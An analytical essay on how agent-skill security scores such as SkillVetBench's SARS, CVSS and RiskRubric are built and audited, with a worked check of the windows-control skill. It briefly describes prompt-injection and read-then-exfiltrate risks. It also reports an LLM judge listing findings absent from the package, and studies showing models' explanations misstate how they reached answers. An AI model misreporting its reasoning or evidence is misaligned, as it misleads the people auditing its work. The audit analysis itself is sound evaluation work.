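The tie depends on numbering the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Numbering them 0, 1, 3 and 9 would preserve their order, but after rescaling to a maximum of 10, the mild skill would drop to 1.1 while the payment tool would still score 3.3. The written descriptions give no reason to prefer either numbering. A designer could justify a choice by asking security reviewers to compare whole skills and picking the numbers that best reproduce their ranking, but Hossain and colleagues do not report doing this.

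A sum also lets low levels offset high ones. A skill with three criteria at level 3 and two at 0 scores at most 6.7, so three criteria alone cannot make a skill High. Hossain and colleagues intended the top of the scale to be narrow, and SARS rated only 48 of the 1,299 evaluations on their leaderboard High or Critical. Having few skills at the top helps when choosing which ones an expert should read first. A marketplace that wants to block anything with one extreme property would do better with a rule based on the single highest level, although that rule would flag every tool that sends email.

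Security teams have long combined ratings in other ways. The standard model in the risk rating method from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, multiplies likelihood by impact. The method also includes a step for adapting the model to each organisation. Multiplication ensures that a terrible but almost impossible event gets a low score, but it has the same difficulty with distances between levels, because a level 4 isn't really twice a level 2.

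A lookup table avoids the assumption that the steps between levels are equal, because somebody decides the value of each cell separately. Traceable's *MCP Risk Score* (2026) describes a product that rates each MCP tool's likelihood and impact, finds the result in a table, and lets customers edit the table. This is practical with two factors, but a table for the five SARS criteria would have 1,024 cells, and somebody would have to justify each one.

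### Letting the model choose categories and a function compute the score

CVSS version 4.0 uses such a table and groups similar cases to keep it small enough to manage. A CVSS vector is a string of categories that describe a vulnerability, such as whether an attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something first, and how badly the attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. SkillVetBench's judge picks the categories, and a fixed function then computes the number in three steps, which Hossain and colleagues describe in the benchmark paper.

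The CVSS function first sorts the categories into six groups and gives each group a severity digit. The 270 valid combinations of digits are called MacroVectors. The function then uses a table to look up the score for the worst vector with the same digits, and subtracts a correction that grows with the distance between that vector and the one being scored. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, derived the table from security experts' comparisons of sample vulnerabilities. The differences between CVSS scores therefore have some basis in expert opinion, which the differences between SARS scores lack.

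This construction makes the arithmetic repeatable, since the same vector always gives the same number and anyone can recompute it with a public calculator. But the judge can still produce different vectors for the same skill on different runs. If it judges that attackers can easily exploit a skill over the network, without an account or any help from the user, and can do severe damage to the system it runs on but none to other systems, the score is 9.3 (Critical). If on another run it judges that the attacker needs an ordinary account, the score is 8.7 (High). Both scores are calculated correctly, but the decimal place makes them look more exact than the judgments they are based on.

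SkillVetBench's prompt fixes two of the choices for all skills, treating every attack as coming over the network and having low complexity. This makes the scores steadier, but a skill that works only with local files then counts as easy to attack remotely. The benchmark paper instead describes a judge that infers both categories from each skill's tool interfaces. Either the two studies used different prompts or one of the descriptions is out of date.

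CVSS also suits some skills badly. It describes software weaknesses that attackers exploit, and it has no category for how easily text can hijack an agent or for what a skill makes possible in combination with others. The malicious skills in the benchmark's "data exposure" category have an average CVSS score of 1.84, and those in its "supply chain" category, which download unverified code, average 2.30. Both scores are rated Low, but the SARS formula gives about 5.1, or Medium, for each category's average levels. The two categories contain only nine skills in total, so the exact averages mean little, but a gap is expected because CVSS was designed for flaws in code.

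Hossain and colleagues cite this gap as their reason for reporting SARS, CVSS and the verdict separately. CVSS measures how exploitable and damaging the skill is as code, SARS measures how dangerous it is when an agent uses it, and the verdict is for sorting skills quickly. Merging them would hide the cases where they conflict, and a low CVSS score beside a high SARS score usefully suggests that the danger is in the instructions. This is a good reason for publishing all three, but the leaderboard still puts a single overall risk label on each skill, and readers in a hurry will use that. In the benchmark paper, the verdict follows from SARS before any test run, so the two can't conflict at that stage.

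### RiskRubric and scores out of 100

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, launched RiskRubric, a rating scheme for AI models, in September 2025. Its *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) extends the scheme to MCP servers and AI agents. The *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases the score on the impact and likelihood of attacks and on how often test attacks succeed. Impact is still a matter of judgement, but success rates are easier to average than levels because the differences between them are meaningful: attacks succeed twice as often on a server with a 40% success rate as on one with a 20% rate.

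The results feed into six "pillars", which a formula combines into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. According to *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026), Security still counts most, although its weight falls from 25% to 20%. The other five pillars now count for 16% each, down from 20% for Reliability and Privacy and up from 15% for Transparency and Safety.

The fifth pillar, Excessive Agency, covers whether a system stays within its scope. It replaces Reputation, which had a weight of only 5% and which, as Catteddu explains, mixed up a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour. The new weights are almost equal, so the alliance has moved away from strong claims about which pillar matters most. If the formula is a plain weighted average, high scores on some pillars can still hide a low score on another. A server with zero for Security and full marks for everything else would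 have scored 75 under the old weights and would score 80 under the new ones. Catteddu mentions further tuning for each type of system, which could reduce or increase this effect.

RiskRubric will publish a confidence index based on how many scanners contributed to a score. This is more informative than a model's statement of its own confidence. As Catteddu describes it, though, the index ignores whether the scanners agree, so three scanners with very different results could produce a higher index than one scanner. Each scanner must also give stable scores "within reasonable bounds" when it tests the same target again, but Catteddu doesn't quantify those bounds. The alliance planned to open the new platform in the third quarter of 2026.

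A model can also produce a 0-to-100 score directly, as in Lunar.dev's MCPX. Without published level descriptions, nobody outside the company can work out what separates a 62 from a 67, or argue that one is the wrong choice. RiskRubric's 100-point scale can at least reflect differences in measured attack results. SARS is coarser than its decimals suggest, because its 1,024 combinations of levels produce only 49 different scores.

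### Experiments with level descriptions

Researchers have mostly used student essays and chatbot answers to study whether written levels bring a judge closer to human graders. None of the following experiments used agent skills, MCP servers or other security artifacts. Essays are a reasonable stand-in because schools have graded them with written levels for decades, but a poor one because students do not normally hide things from the grader, as someone submitting a malicious tool might.

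*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviews the essay studies. Many of them report quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. The review treats values from 0.61 to 0.80 as good. The reported values vary widely, even within single studies. Agreement tended to be stronger when the model received a detailed rubric and example essays. But this comparison is across studies that used different essays and models, and it can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the examples.

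*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) summarises a study that varied the rubric for scoring essays and for checking whether chatbots follow instructions. Representative examples and added context tended to bring models closer to human graders, while a more complex rubric moved them further away. SkillVetBench's prompt describes the levels for all five criteria but, in the abridged version that Hossain and colleagues print, includes no examples of scored skills. If the study's result carries over to scoring skills, adding a few examples would be an easy improvement.

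In its main experiment, *Agreement Without Alignment* clarified the wording of its rubrics without using any human grades. The model judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. This suggests that adding a sentence to SARS that assigns passwords to DG 2 or DG 3 would probably make judges more consistent. Their agreement with security experts would depend on whether the sentence assigns passwords to the level those experts would choose.

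Some level descriptions are also easier to apply than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges came closest to human graders when a description referred to something visible in the text. When a level seemed to depend on background knowledge, such as how an essay compares with those of other English learners, all the language-model judges differed from the human graders in the same direction. The results don't show whether the cause was literal reading, similar training or a tendency to avoid the top levels.

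By this standard, irreversibility should be one of the easier SARS criteria to judge, because a command that deletes files is visible in the skill. Blast radius and chain amplification should be harder, because they depend on who will install the skill and what else the agent can use, which the package doesn't show. Both of these criteria have the full weight of 2, so the formula may give extra influence to two of the levels that a judge is least able to get right, though nobody appears to have tested this.

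Describing each level also makes clear what a score means, which is useful even if the descriptions don't improve agreement. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of open language models, describes every level for this reason, despite studies suggesting that judges may match people better when the prompt simply asks for a score. Clarity seems like the right priority for a security score that can get someone's skill removed from a marketplace.

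### Experiments with separate criteria and longer scales

SkillVetBench's judge scores all five criteria in one answer, but it could score each in a separate call. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared three ways of asking models to grade graduate students' academic English on nine criteria. Agreement with human graders tended to be higher when the model scored each criterion separately, but the scores from all three methods were close. The rubric study summarised in *Agreement Without Alignment* also found that separate calls tended to help. For SARS, separate calls would probably bring only a small gain and would require five calls per skill instead of one.

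Scoring every criterion in a single call may produce a halo effect, in which a grader's general impression influences each score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 model judges with a pre-registered analysis (one fixed in advance), measured how strongly a grader's scores on different criteria moved together after accounting for the essay's real quality. In the planned comparison, the models averaged about 0.26 against a human baseline of 0.148, a gap just above the 0.10 margin set beforehand. Only 5 of the 12 judges exceeded that margin individually.

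A different calibration, which estimated essay quality from human and model grades together, reversed the result. The median model then had a halo of 0.19 on one set of essays, where the two human graders had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on another set, where the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. The audit concludes that halo figures from studies with different calibrations are not comparable, and that this applies to its own planned comparison too. So there is no good evidence yet that models show more halo than people do. In one way, halo matters more for SARS than for essays, because Hossain and colleagues defend their weights by pointing out that the criteria rise and fall together, and part of that pattern could come from the judge.

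The number of levels also affects how closely a model's scores match people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 12 people and 6 models rated material from six benchmarks on three numerical scales. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, lowest on the 0 to 10 scale, and in between on the third, so it does not simply fall as scales get longer. The people agreed closely among themselves, and so did the models, even where the two groups differed. The 0 to 5 scale was not the best on every benchmark, and agreement also depended on the model and the task. It was strongest for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and for recognising toxic text, where the criteria are relatively clear.

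These results give some reason to distrust marks out of ten, but they do not show whether SARS's four levels are better or worse than six, because the experiment did not include a 0-to-3 scale. The Salamandra team's experience also suggests using short scales. When they tried to write five levels for some criteria, they found the distinctions too fine even for expert graders and switched to a yes-or-no question.

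Short scales cause a problem of their own if a model avoids the lowest and highest levels. *MAGIC* (2025) compared human grades for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, with grades from Google's Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The human graders used the full range on each criterion, while the model's scores stayed close to the average. If a SARS judge did the same, it would use only levels 1 and 2, so its scores would always fall between 3.3 and 6.7 and it could never rate a skill High.

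## What an auditor can check in a published score

On SkillVetBench's leaderboard, each skill has three tabbed reports, which cover SARS, the CVSS vector, and how the judge's review compares with ClawHub's. The SARS report shows the composite score, the formula and a bar for each of the five criteria. Clicking a bar opens a panel that describes all four levels of that criterion and highlights the one the judge assigned, so a reader who sees a 3 for irreversibility can check what a 2 would have meant. Each of the skill's security findings has a quoted passage and an identifier such as SKV-001.

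Hossain and colleagues write that this display makes the score assignment fully auditable. It makes much of the assignment auditable, but it doesn't connect the levels to the findings. Each finding has a vulnerability category, such as prompt injection, but no SARS criterion. The benchmark paper by Hossain and colleagues describes a written rationale for every level, yet the prompt template printed in the leaderboard paper specifies only five integers as the judge's output. The full prompt may specify more. If it doesn't, the reader sees a level and its definition but has to guess which passage of the skill the judge matched to it.

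### Four steps

Checking a score of this kind takes four steps:

1. Find the evidence. Search the package for the passage that is supposed to support the level. If the passage isn't there, the objection is already complete.
2. Compare the passage with the description of the assigned level, and with the levels directly above and below it.
3. Recompute the total with the level that fits best, and see whether the severity band changes.
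4. Record the objection, with the exact version of the artifact, the passage, both levels and both totals, so that somebody else can repeat the comparison.

It is better for an auditor to choose a level before looking at the highlighted one, because it's easy to talk yourself into agreeing with an answer already on the screen. Hossain and colleagues don't describe a way to file an objection on the leaderboard, so for now the fourth step means writing to them or publishing the objection elsewhere.

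### The five levels of windows-control

SkillVetBench's judge gave windows-control, the skill that lets an agent operate a Windows desktop, 3 for Instruction Fidelity Risk (IFR), 2 for Data Gravity (DG), 3 for irreversibility, 1 for Blast Radius (BR) and 3 for Chain Amplification (CA). The weighted sum is 21.5, and dividing by 2.7 gives 7.96, which rounds to the published 8.0. The arithmetic is correct, so an auditor could object only to the levels the judge assigned.

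The evidence is public because ClawHub's marketplace page for the *Windows Control* skill reproduces the whole SKILL.md, which describes 23 small scripts for clicking, typing, reading windows, taking screenshots and answering dialog boxes.

The paper scores irreversibility at 3 on the grounds that file writes, keystrokes and screen captures are irreversible. The description of level 3 lists deletions, sent messages, financial transactions and published posts, and a screen capture is none of these. It changes nothing on the computer except perhaps adding a file, which the user can delete. Nobody can take back a leaked screenshot, but the rubric scores the sensitivity of data under DG. Whether a keystroke is reversible depends on the keystroke, and SKILL.md advises the agent to prefer actions that ctrl+z can undo.

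Level 3 is defensible, even though the published reason for it is poor. SKILL.md shows how to click "Submit" in Chrome and "Yes" in a dialog box, and an agent that can do those things can send an email or pay a bill. An auditor should say whether they object to the level or to the reason, because a marketplace could fairly answer an objection to the reason by supplying a better one.

The reason given for the CA score of 3 is "high multi-agent amplification potential", which only restates the name of the criterion. Judging from SKILL.md, the most obvious danger in combination is that windows-control reads private text and another skill sends it out. Level 2 seems the closer fit, since its description gives this pattern, read-then-exfiltrate, as an example. The description of level 3 also includes exfiltration, along with spreading to other systems and gaining lasting access. SKILL.md mentions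 neither spreading nor lasting access, but an agent that can open a terminal and type into it could do both.

The paper gives no reasons for DG and BR. Here is how all five levels compare with the text of the skill:

| Criterion | Assigned | Relevant content of SKILL.md | Defensible levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 3 | Free text becomes an argument to a script, or keystrokes in any program | 2 or 3 |
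| DG | 2 | Reads any open window or the whole screen | 2 or 3 |
| Irreversibility | 3 | Types, saves, closes windows, clicks "Submit" and "Yes" | 2 or 3 |
| BR | 1 | Controls one user's desktop, including any accounts left open | 0 to 3 |
| CA | 3 | Reads data that another skill could send, types into any program | 2 or 3 |

Lowering irreversibility and CA by one level each gives 18 / 2.7 = 6.7, which is Medium. Lowering any one of the five criteria by one level leaves the skill High, at 7.2 or 7.4, while lowering any two makes it Medium. The High rating is therefore less sensitive to a single change than the inbox cleaner's rating in the paper's worked example, which would drop to Medium if one level changed.

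But an auditor who always chose the lowest defensible level would get 5.2, and one who always chose the highest would get 10.0. The range is this wide mainly because windows-control can do almost anything its user could do with a mouse and keyboard. The rubric doesn't specify whether to score what a skill does itself or what it makes possible, which are nearly the same for a narrow tool but very different for this one. Adding a sentence to the rubric to settle this would probably improve consistency more than refining the wording of the individual levels.

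### The seven findings

The findings are easier to check than the levels, because they name things that are either in the package or not.

SKV-001 is a critical-severity finding of command injection. It quotes the command `py screenshot.py > output.b64`, which does appear in SKILL.md. But SkillVetBench defines this category as shell commands whose structure or arguments depend on user-controlled input, and the quoted command is a fixed example, including its filename. SKV-002 reports unsafe file operations on the same filename, although that category requires a path that an attacker can influence. SKV-004 reports data exfiltration through Base64-encoded screen content. The skill does encode screenshots in Base64, which represents binary data as text. But the category also requires a route by which the data leaves, and ClawHub's reviewer noted that the instructions send nothing to external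 endpoints. The screenshot does go to the agent, and so possibly to the company hosting the agent's model, but that is true of anything an agent reads.

The other four findings concern `eval()` (a function that runs text as code), sudo or administrator actions, writes to persistent memory, and changes to the agent's intermediate goals. None of these appears in SKILL.md, but the scripts could contain some of them. A later ClawHub audit reported no findings from static analysis, which flags dynamic code execution according to Koc and colleagues. The scripts therefore probably don't call `eval()`, though a simple pattern search could miss a call.

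There are also signs that the judge never saw the scripts. In its comparison report, SkillVetBench passes the skill on installation because the skill relies only on pre-installed Python libraries such as pyautogui and pillow. SKILL.md marks both libraries as "installed", which presumably describes the author's own computer. ClawHub's reviewer, which examined the scripts, found that they also need pywinauto and pygetwindow, which SKILL.md never mentions. A judge that had read the code would probably have noticed these two extra libraries. If the judge read only SKILL.md, it can't have found `eval()` in the package.

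The report on windows-control lists six dangerous patterns: `os.system()`, `subprocess.call()`, `eval()`, Base64 encoding, sudo, and admin actions. Only Base64 is in SKILL.md. Hossain and colleagues elsewhere give practically the same six as examples of what they check for in their reports. They may have taken the examples from this report, or the full prompt may include the list and the judge may have copied it out as though it had found every pattern on it.

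The judge's complaint about the skill's purpose is also wrong. According to the complaint, windows-control offers "basic desktop control" but hides advanced features such as reading on-screen information and handling dialogs. However, the skill's description begins "Full Windows desktop control", and SKILL.md has a heading for each of those features.

So the skill's author could reasonably contest most of the findings in an afternoon, using a text search. This is an advantage of SkillVetBench's format, because if the judge had returned only "Critical", nobody could have discovered that some of its evidence was missing from the skill's instructions.

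### The CVSS vector

The judge also gave windows-control a CVSS score of 10.0. According to the vector, an attacker could exploit the skill over the network, with low complexity and without an account or any action by the user, and the attack would severely damage both the affected system and other systems. The standard function returns 10.0 for this vector, so the arithmetic is again correct.

SkillVetBench's prompt fixes the attack vector and complexity for every skill, so an auditor who clicks on "Network" sees the same value that every other skill gets. The CVSS 4.0 specification uses this value for software that attackers can reach through a network connection, but the scripts in windows-control run locally and don't listen for connections. Text on a web page could still hijack an agent that reads the page with the skill, but this is arguably closer to an attack through a malicious document,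 which the specification classes as a local attack that needs a user's involvement.

The vector's value for exploit maturity, "Attacked", has no support, since the judge saw only the package and Hossain and colleagues cite no attack on windows-control. Removing the value leaves the score at 10.0, because CVSS assumes the worst when this category is blank. Changing it to "Unreported", which means no known attacks or exploit code, lowers the score to 9.1, which is still Critical. The error matters mainly because a security team that sees "Attacked" may treat the case as an emergency.

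The CVSS vector is also in some tension with the SARS levels. It rates the impact on systems beyond the one attacked as high, while BR 1 means the harm is limited to a bounded group such as a shared workspace. Both can be true, since one person or team can own several systems. But if the skill could severely damage outside systems, BR should be 3, and SARS would rise to 9.4. If it couldn't damage them at all, the CVSS score would fall to 9.3. An auditor can look for conflicts like this without knowing anything about the skill.

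Finally, it isn't clear which vulnerability the 10.0 describes. CVSS is designed to score one vulnerability at a time, but SkillVetBench prompts the model for a single vector to cover the "worst/aggregate finding". Windows-control has seven findings, three of them critical. An author who fixed the supposed command injection couldn't tell whether the score should change.

### Malicious or suspicious

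Hossain and colleagues' judge rated windows-control malicious with high confidence, while the ClawHub marketplace rated it suspicious with medium confidence. They interpret this difference as under-detection by ClawHub, and they think the points where the two reviews differ show which aspect of security the marketplace missed.

That conclusion holds only if the harsher review is correct, and a disagreement doesn't show that it is. The judge might be overstating the risk, or both verdicts might be wrong. Both might also be right, because they may answer different questions. Koc and colleagues explain that "suspicious" at ClawHub means someone should review the skill before trusting it, and that the label covers broad authority and risky defaults as well as possible abuse. A tool that can operate any program on the computer easily qualifies, even if nobody thinks its author is malicious.

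If every gap between the reviews is a miss by the milder one, then SkillVetBench also missed a risk. Its judge passed the skill on installation, whereas ClawHub warned in April that the required Python packages were undeclared and that users might install them from untrusted sources. The scripts import libraries that SKILL.md doesn't list, and this independent evidence makes ClawHub's warning the better answer here.

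The harsher verdict also doesn't meet the benchmark paper's standard, which requires a harmful test run for any rating worse than "suspicious". The leaderboard never runs skills, so under that standard the judge could have rated the skill "suspicious" at most, and the two reviews would have agreed.

The milder verdict looks better supported by the published evidence. SKILL.md openly describes a dangerous capability. ClawHub's reviewer also found something close to an exploitable weakness. If the agent doesn't specify a window, one script searches every visible window and clicks the first match. None of the reviews quotes anything that suggests the author meant harm. ClawHub's *Windows Control* (2026), a scan report from 1 May, describes the skill as coherent and "not visibly malicious".

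ClawHub's verdict is an unreliable standard for checking a score. Its reviewer rated version 1.0.0 of the windows-control skill benign, with medium confidence, in late March and again in mid-April, but the verdict on 1 May was "Review". The version number hadn't changed. Over the same version, VirusTotal's results moved in the opposite direction, from suspicious in March and April to clean on all 64 antivirus engines in late May. The headings of ClawHub's reviews changed between April and May, so the marketplace most likely changed its reviewer, rather than the author changing the skill.

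It's unclear which of these reviews SkillVetBench compared itself with. Hossain and colleagues report 6.6 thousand interactions for windows-control. ClawHub's page showed 6.3 thousand in late March and 6.9 thousand in mid-April, which suggests that the marketplace data was several weeks old when the judge evaluated the skill on 24 May. But the review they describe matches neither the March text nor the April text, and the verdict in both was benign. A date and a saved copy of the official review would have shown which one they used.

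### Whether the written reason caused the score

Even if an auditor checks everything above and finds no errors, the model could have produced the score in a way unrelated to the reasons published beside it.

A language model generates its explanation of a score as further text, and research on other tasks has found that such explanations can be plausible but wrong about how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. In some cases, adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, so the hint had evidently influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

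In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two processes working in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Both experiments show that a sensible explanation is weak evidence about how a model reached its answer. They can't be used to estimate how often the explanation for a SARS level misrepresents how the model chose it, because neither involved a judge scoring software and both used models other than SkillVetBench's. SkillVetBench's printed template adds to the doubt because it has the judge give the levels before the findings.

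For example, ClawHub's two May reviews of windows-control list the same four risks with the same severities: High for tool misuse, Medium for identity abuse, Medium for memory poisoning and Low for supply chain. On 1 May, the reviewer cited the code that searches every visible window as evidence of tool misuse, and the sentence about full desktop control as evidence of identity abuse. In the late-May audit, it swapped the two. Both passages reasonably support both findings, so the swap isn't an error, but it suggests that the reviewer may form a general impression of the risk and then pick a passage to support it.

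A more direct test is to remove the quoted passage and score the skill again. If irreversibility stays at 3 after the tester deletes every line about screen captures, the captures weren't necessary for that level, even if the judge's explanation cites them. The tester would have to run both versions many times, because the judge samples its answers and a single changed level could be chance. The tester would also have to remove passages in combination, since two passages may each be enough alone to produce the level. With a judge as small as SkillVetBench's, these runs take little compute. Hossain and colleagues don't report having tried this test.

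In an appeal, the cause of a score may matter less than whether the package supports it. Level 3 is justified if the package contains a passage that meets the description of level 3, even if the judge reached that score by accident. The cause matters more for predicting how the judge will score the next skill. A judge that assigns 3 because it recognises payments and deletions will probably score a payment tool correctly even if the wording is unfamiliar, but one that assigns 3 to anything with "full control" in the description will not, and its explanations could look equally good until then.

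### Whether the level is right and the criteria are enough

A level can be wrong even when its description is clear and the quotation is real. Windows-control, for example, could read a password from the screen, which fits both DG 2 and DG 3, and an auditor who sees both descriptions still can't decide between them. The display shows which level the judge chose, but only people who know the subject can decide whether it is right, preferably by scoring a set of skills independently and comparing their levels with the judge's.

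The criteria can also miss a risk altogether. ClawHub's most serious finding about windows-control is that an agent might click, type or save in the wrong application. This can happen without an attacker, simply because the agent asks for a button called "OK" when two windows have one. None of the SARS criteria measures how likely such an accident is. IFR concerns someone diverting the skill, while irreversibility and BR describe how bad the result would be. A version of the skill that required the agent to name the window would be noticeably safer but could receive the same five levels.

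ClawHub also listed windows-control as having an unknown source and no homepage. A user deciding whether to let a stranger's program control the desktop would want to know this, but it doesn't affect SARS either. An auditor who checks only the published levels will miss these gaps, because every level can be correct even when the list of criteria is too short. To find the gaps, an auditor can read the skill first, list everything that looks dangerous, and then check which items no criterion covers.

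### The audit record

Someone who wants to repeat an evaluation needs more than a leaderboard row. The following table lists what a record must include to make this possible, and what Hossain and colleagues describe.

| Part of the record | Why it matters | SkillVetBench |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the artifact | Identifies the exact files | Re-evaluates when the version changes; no hash described |
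| Prompt and rubric version | A changed sentence can change the levels | Code is public; no prompt version on each row described |
| Model version | Different models give different scores | Model name on each row |
| Settings | Affect how much answers vary | Temperature and top_p in the paper; no random seed reported |
| Raw output | Shows what the model wrote before any processing | Structured reports and CSV export |
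| Errors and cuts | Show what the judge didn't examine | Error rows, and a log of shortened skills |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Version numbers are a poor substitute because authors choose them. The last lines of windows-control's SKILL.md give its version as 2.0, while ClawHub lists the package as 1.0.0. ClawHub does use hashes for some results. Its *Handsfree Windows Control* (2026), the record of a VirusTotal scan of a different skill, gives the artifact's hash and the time of the scan to the minute. However, it lists the source of the accompanying analysis only as "palm", which doesn't identify a model version.

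The raw output would have been especially useful for windows-control, because it would show whether the judge wrote `eval()` in a finding or a later step added it, and whether the judge gave a reason for BR 1 that the paper left out. An answer is a few pages of text at most, so it takes almost no space to store. The complete input is just as important, because it would show whether the judge was given the scripts. Without it, readers have to infer this from a list of Python libraries.

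Koc and colleagues recommend that future versions of the ClawHub dataset preserve artifact revisions, scanner versions and run times, and model and policy versions. Before publishing the current release, they removed 387 values that looked like passwords or keys, along with private identifiers. This was right, but a scanner that flagged an exposed key in the original will not flag it in the redacted copy. They warn that reproducing every decision exactly may require the scanner metadata as well as the published text.

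Even a complete record is of limited use if the judge model is no longer available. SkillVetBench uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and Alibaba has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can keep running it, whatever Alibaba does later. At the usual 16 bits per number, the weights take up about 30 gigabytes, which fits on a single large graphics card. A rerun may still not reproduce the result exactly, because the judge generates words partly at random and the leaderboard lets users choose between backends, the services that run the model. Backends can round numbers differently, and a tiny difference in a probability is sometimes enough to change a word. The record should therefore name the backend and the exact weights file as well as the model.

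Hossain and colleagues call one of the judges in their benchmark paper Llama-3.1-7B, but Meta released Llama 3.1 only in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They probably mean the 8-billion version. Someone trying to reproduce their results would have to guess which size they used, and whether it was the base model or the one Meta trained to follow instructions.

ClawScan's verdicts are harder to reproduce. GPT-5.5 produced nearly all of them, and it runs only on servers that OpenAI controls, so outsiders can't keep a copy. Once OpenAI withdraws or changes the model, an author contesting an old verdict can check the quoted evidence and the reasoning but can't rerun the same model. A marketplace that uses a hosted model can preserve a record of each decision only by saving the full input and raw output at the time.

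## Whether repeated runs and different judges give the same score

A marketplace may score the same skill twice with the same rubric and get different results for three reasons. The judge generates text partly at random, so it may assign different levels on a second run. The model's developer may have released a new version between runs, or the marketplace may have switched to a different judge. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of randomness, but it doesn't correct for a new version or a different judge, either of which may score every skill higher or lower than before.

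An experiment can separate these causes by keeping the skills and the rubric fixed and changing one thing at a time. For example, it could score 100 skills five times with the current judge, five times with its successor and five times with another company's judge, for 1,500 evaluations in total. Even a comparison between judges needs the repeated runs, because if each judge scores each skill only once, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement would also appear between two runs of the same judge.

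Hossain and colleagues acknowledge in their leaderboard paper that SkillVetBench's scores vary between runs and that a model upgrade could shift the whole leaderboard, but they measure only the effect of changing the judge.

SkillVetBench's low temperature reduces the randomness but does not remove it. At that setting, a judge split 60–40 between two levels outputs the likelier one about 88% of the time, so two runs give the same level about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). If all five SARS levels were split this way, and the judge decided each one independently, two runs would match on all five less than a third of the time. Windows-control may be such a case, since at least two levels were defensible on every criterion.

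### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of skills that get the same result from both runs or both judges. It can be high even when the judges are guessing. If two judges each call a random 2% of skills malicious, they agree on about 96% of skills, because both call nearly everything harmless.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge flagged skills at random at its own flag rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. The two guessing judges have a kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but also works with more than two sets of scores and with missing scores.

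Ordinary kappa treats a 2 against a 3 as seriously as a 0 against a 3. For ordered levels, researchers therefore often use weighted kappa, which usually squares the difference between the two levels:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two judges score irreversibility for 100 skills, and each judge uses each of the four levels 25 times. The average squared difference between their scores would be 2.5 by chance. If the judges agree on 60 skills and are one level apart on the other 40, the average squared difference is 0.4 and weighted kappa is 0.84. If all 40 disagreements are instead between 0 and 3, the average is 3.6 and weighted kappa is −0.44. Ordinary kappa is 0.47 in both cases.

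The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores such as SARS. The version that measures absolute agreement is

ICC = variance between skills / (variance between skills + variance between judges or runs + remaining variance)

If one judge always scores two points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly but their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is below 1. The ICC also depends on which skills are in the test. If the skills' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the skills are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1, the ICC falls to 0.5, even though the judge is as noisy as before. A judge with a high ICC on a test set that mixes blatant malware with harmless skills may therefore have a lower one in a marketplace where most skills look similar.

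### SkillVetBench's comparison of four judges

In their benchmark paper, Hossain and colleagues ran four judges on what they describe as the same fixed set of skills, with the same scoring. The last five rows of the table give the average level on each criterion:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills flagged as vulnerable | 95% | 78% | 43% | 35% |
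| Mean SARS | 5.06 | 4.99 | 5.57 | 1.74 |
| Median SARS | 5.40 | 5.90 | 6.70 | 0.00 |
| Findings per skill | 2.48 | 4.17 | 6.50 | 1.07 |
| Instruction Fidelity Risk | 1.83 | 1.64 | 1.83 | 0.70 |
| Data Gravity | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| Irreversibility | 1.53 | 1.52 | 2.01 | 0.47 |
| Blast Radius | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.44 | 0.47 |
| Chain Amplification | 1.84 | 1.72 | 1.64 | 0.45 |

Mixtral's average levels are less than half those of the other three models on every criterion, and at least half of its SARS scores are zero.

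Qwen2.5-32B and the larger Llama model gave similar average scores, differing by at most 0.22 on any criterion. But similar averages don't show that two judges agree about individual skills. If one judge gave half the skills a 0 and the other half a 3, and a second judge did the reverse, both would average 1.5 but disagree as much as possible about every skill.

Llama-3.2-3B's results are hard to reconcile. Its median SARS is 6.70, so at least half of its scores are at the top of the Medium band or above it, yet it flagged only 43% of skills as Medium or higher. Either the averages leave out some skills, or the model's overall risk label often contradicted its own levels. The second is possible because SkillVetBench has no formula that ties the label to the levels.

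### Is the range really 35% to 95%?

Both papers report detection rates from 35% to 95%, depending on the judge. The 35% seems sound, but the 95% is probably a count that somebody mistook for a percentage.

The leaderboard paper also has a row for Qwen2.5-32B, with the same mean CVSS score (2.97), mean SARS (5.06) and findings per skill (2.48) as the benchmark paper. But in the leaderboard paper, Hossain and colleagues report 120 evaluations and a flag rate of 79.2% (95 of 120). They describe the two tables as covering different sets of skills, but three averages from different sets are very unlikely to match to two decimal places by chance.

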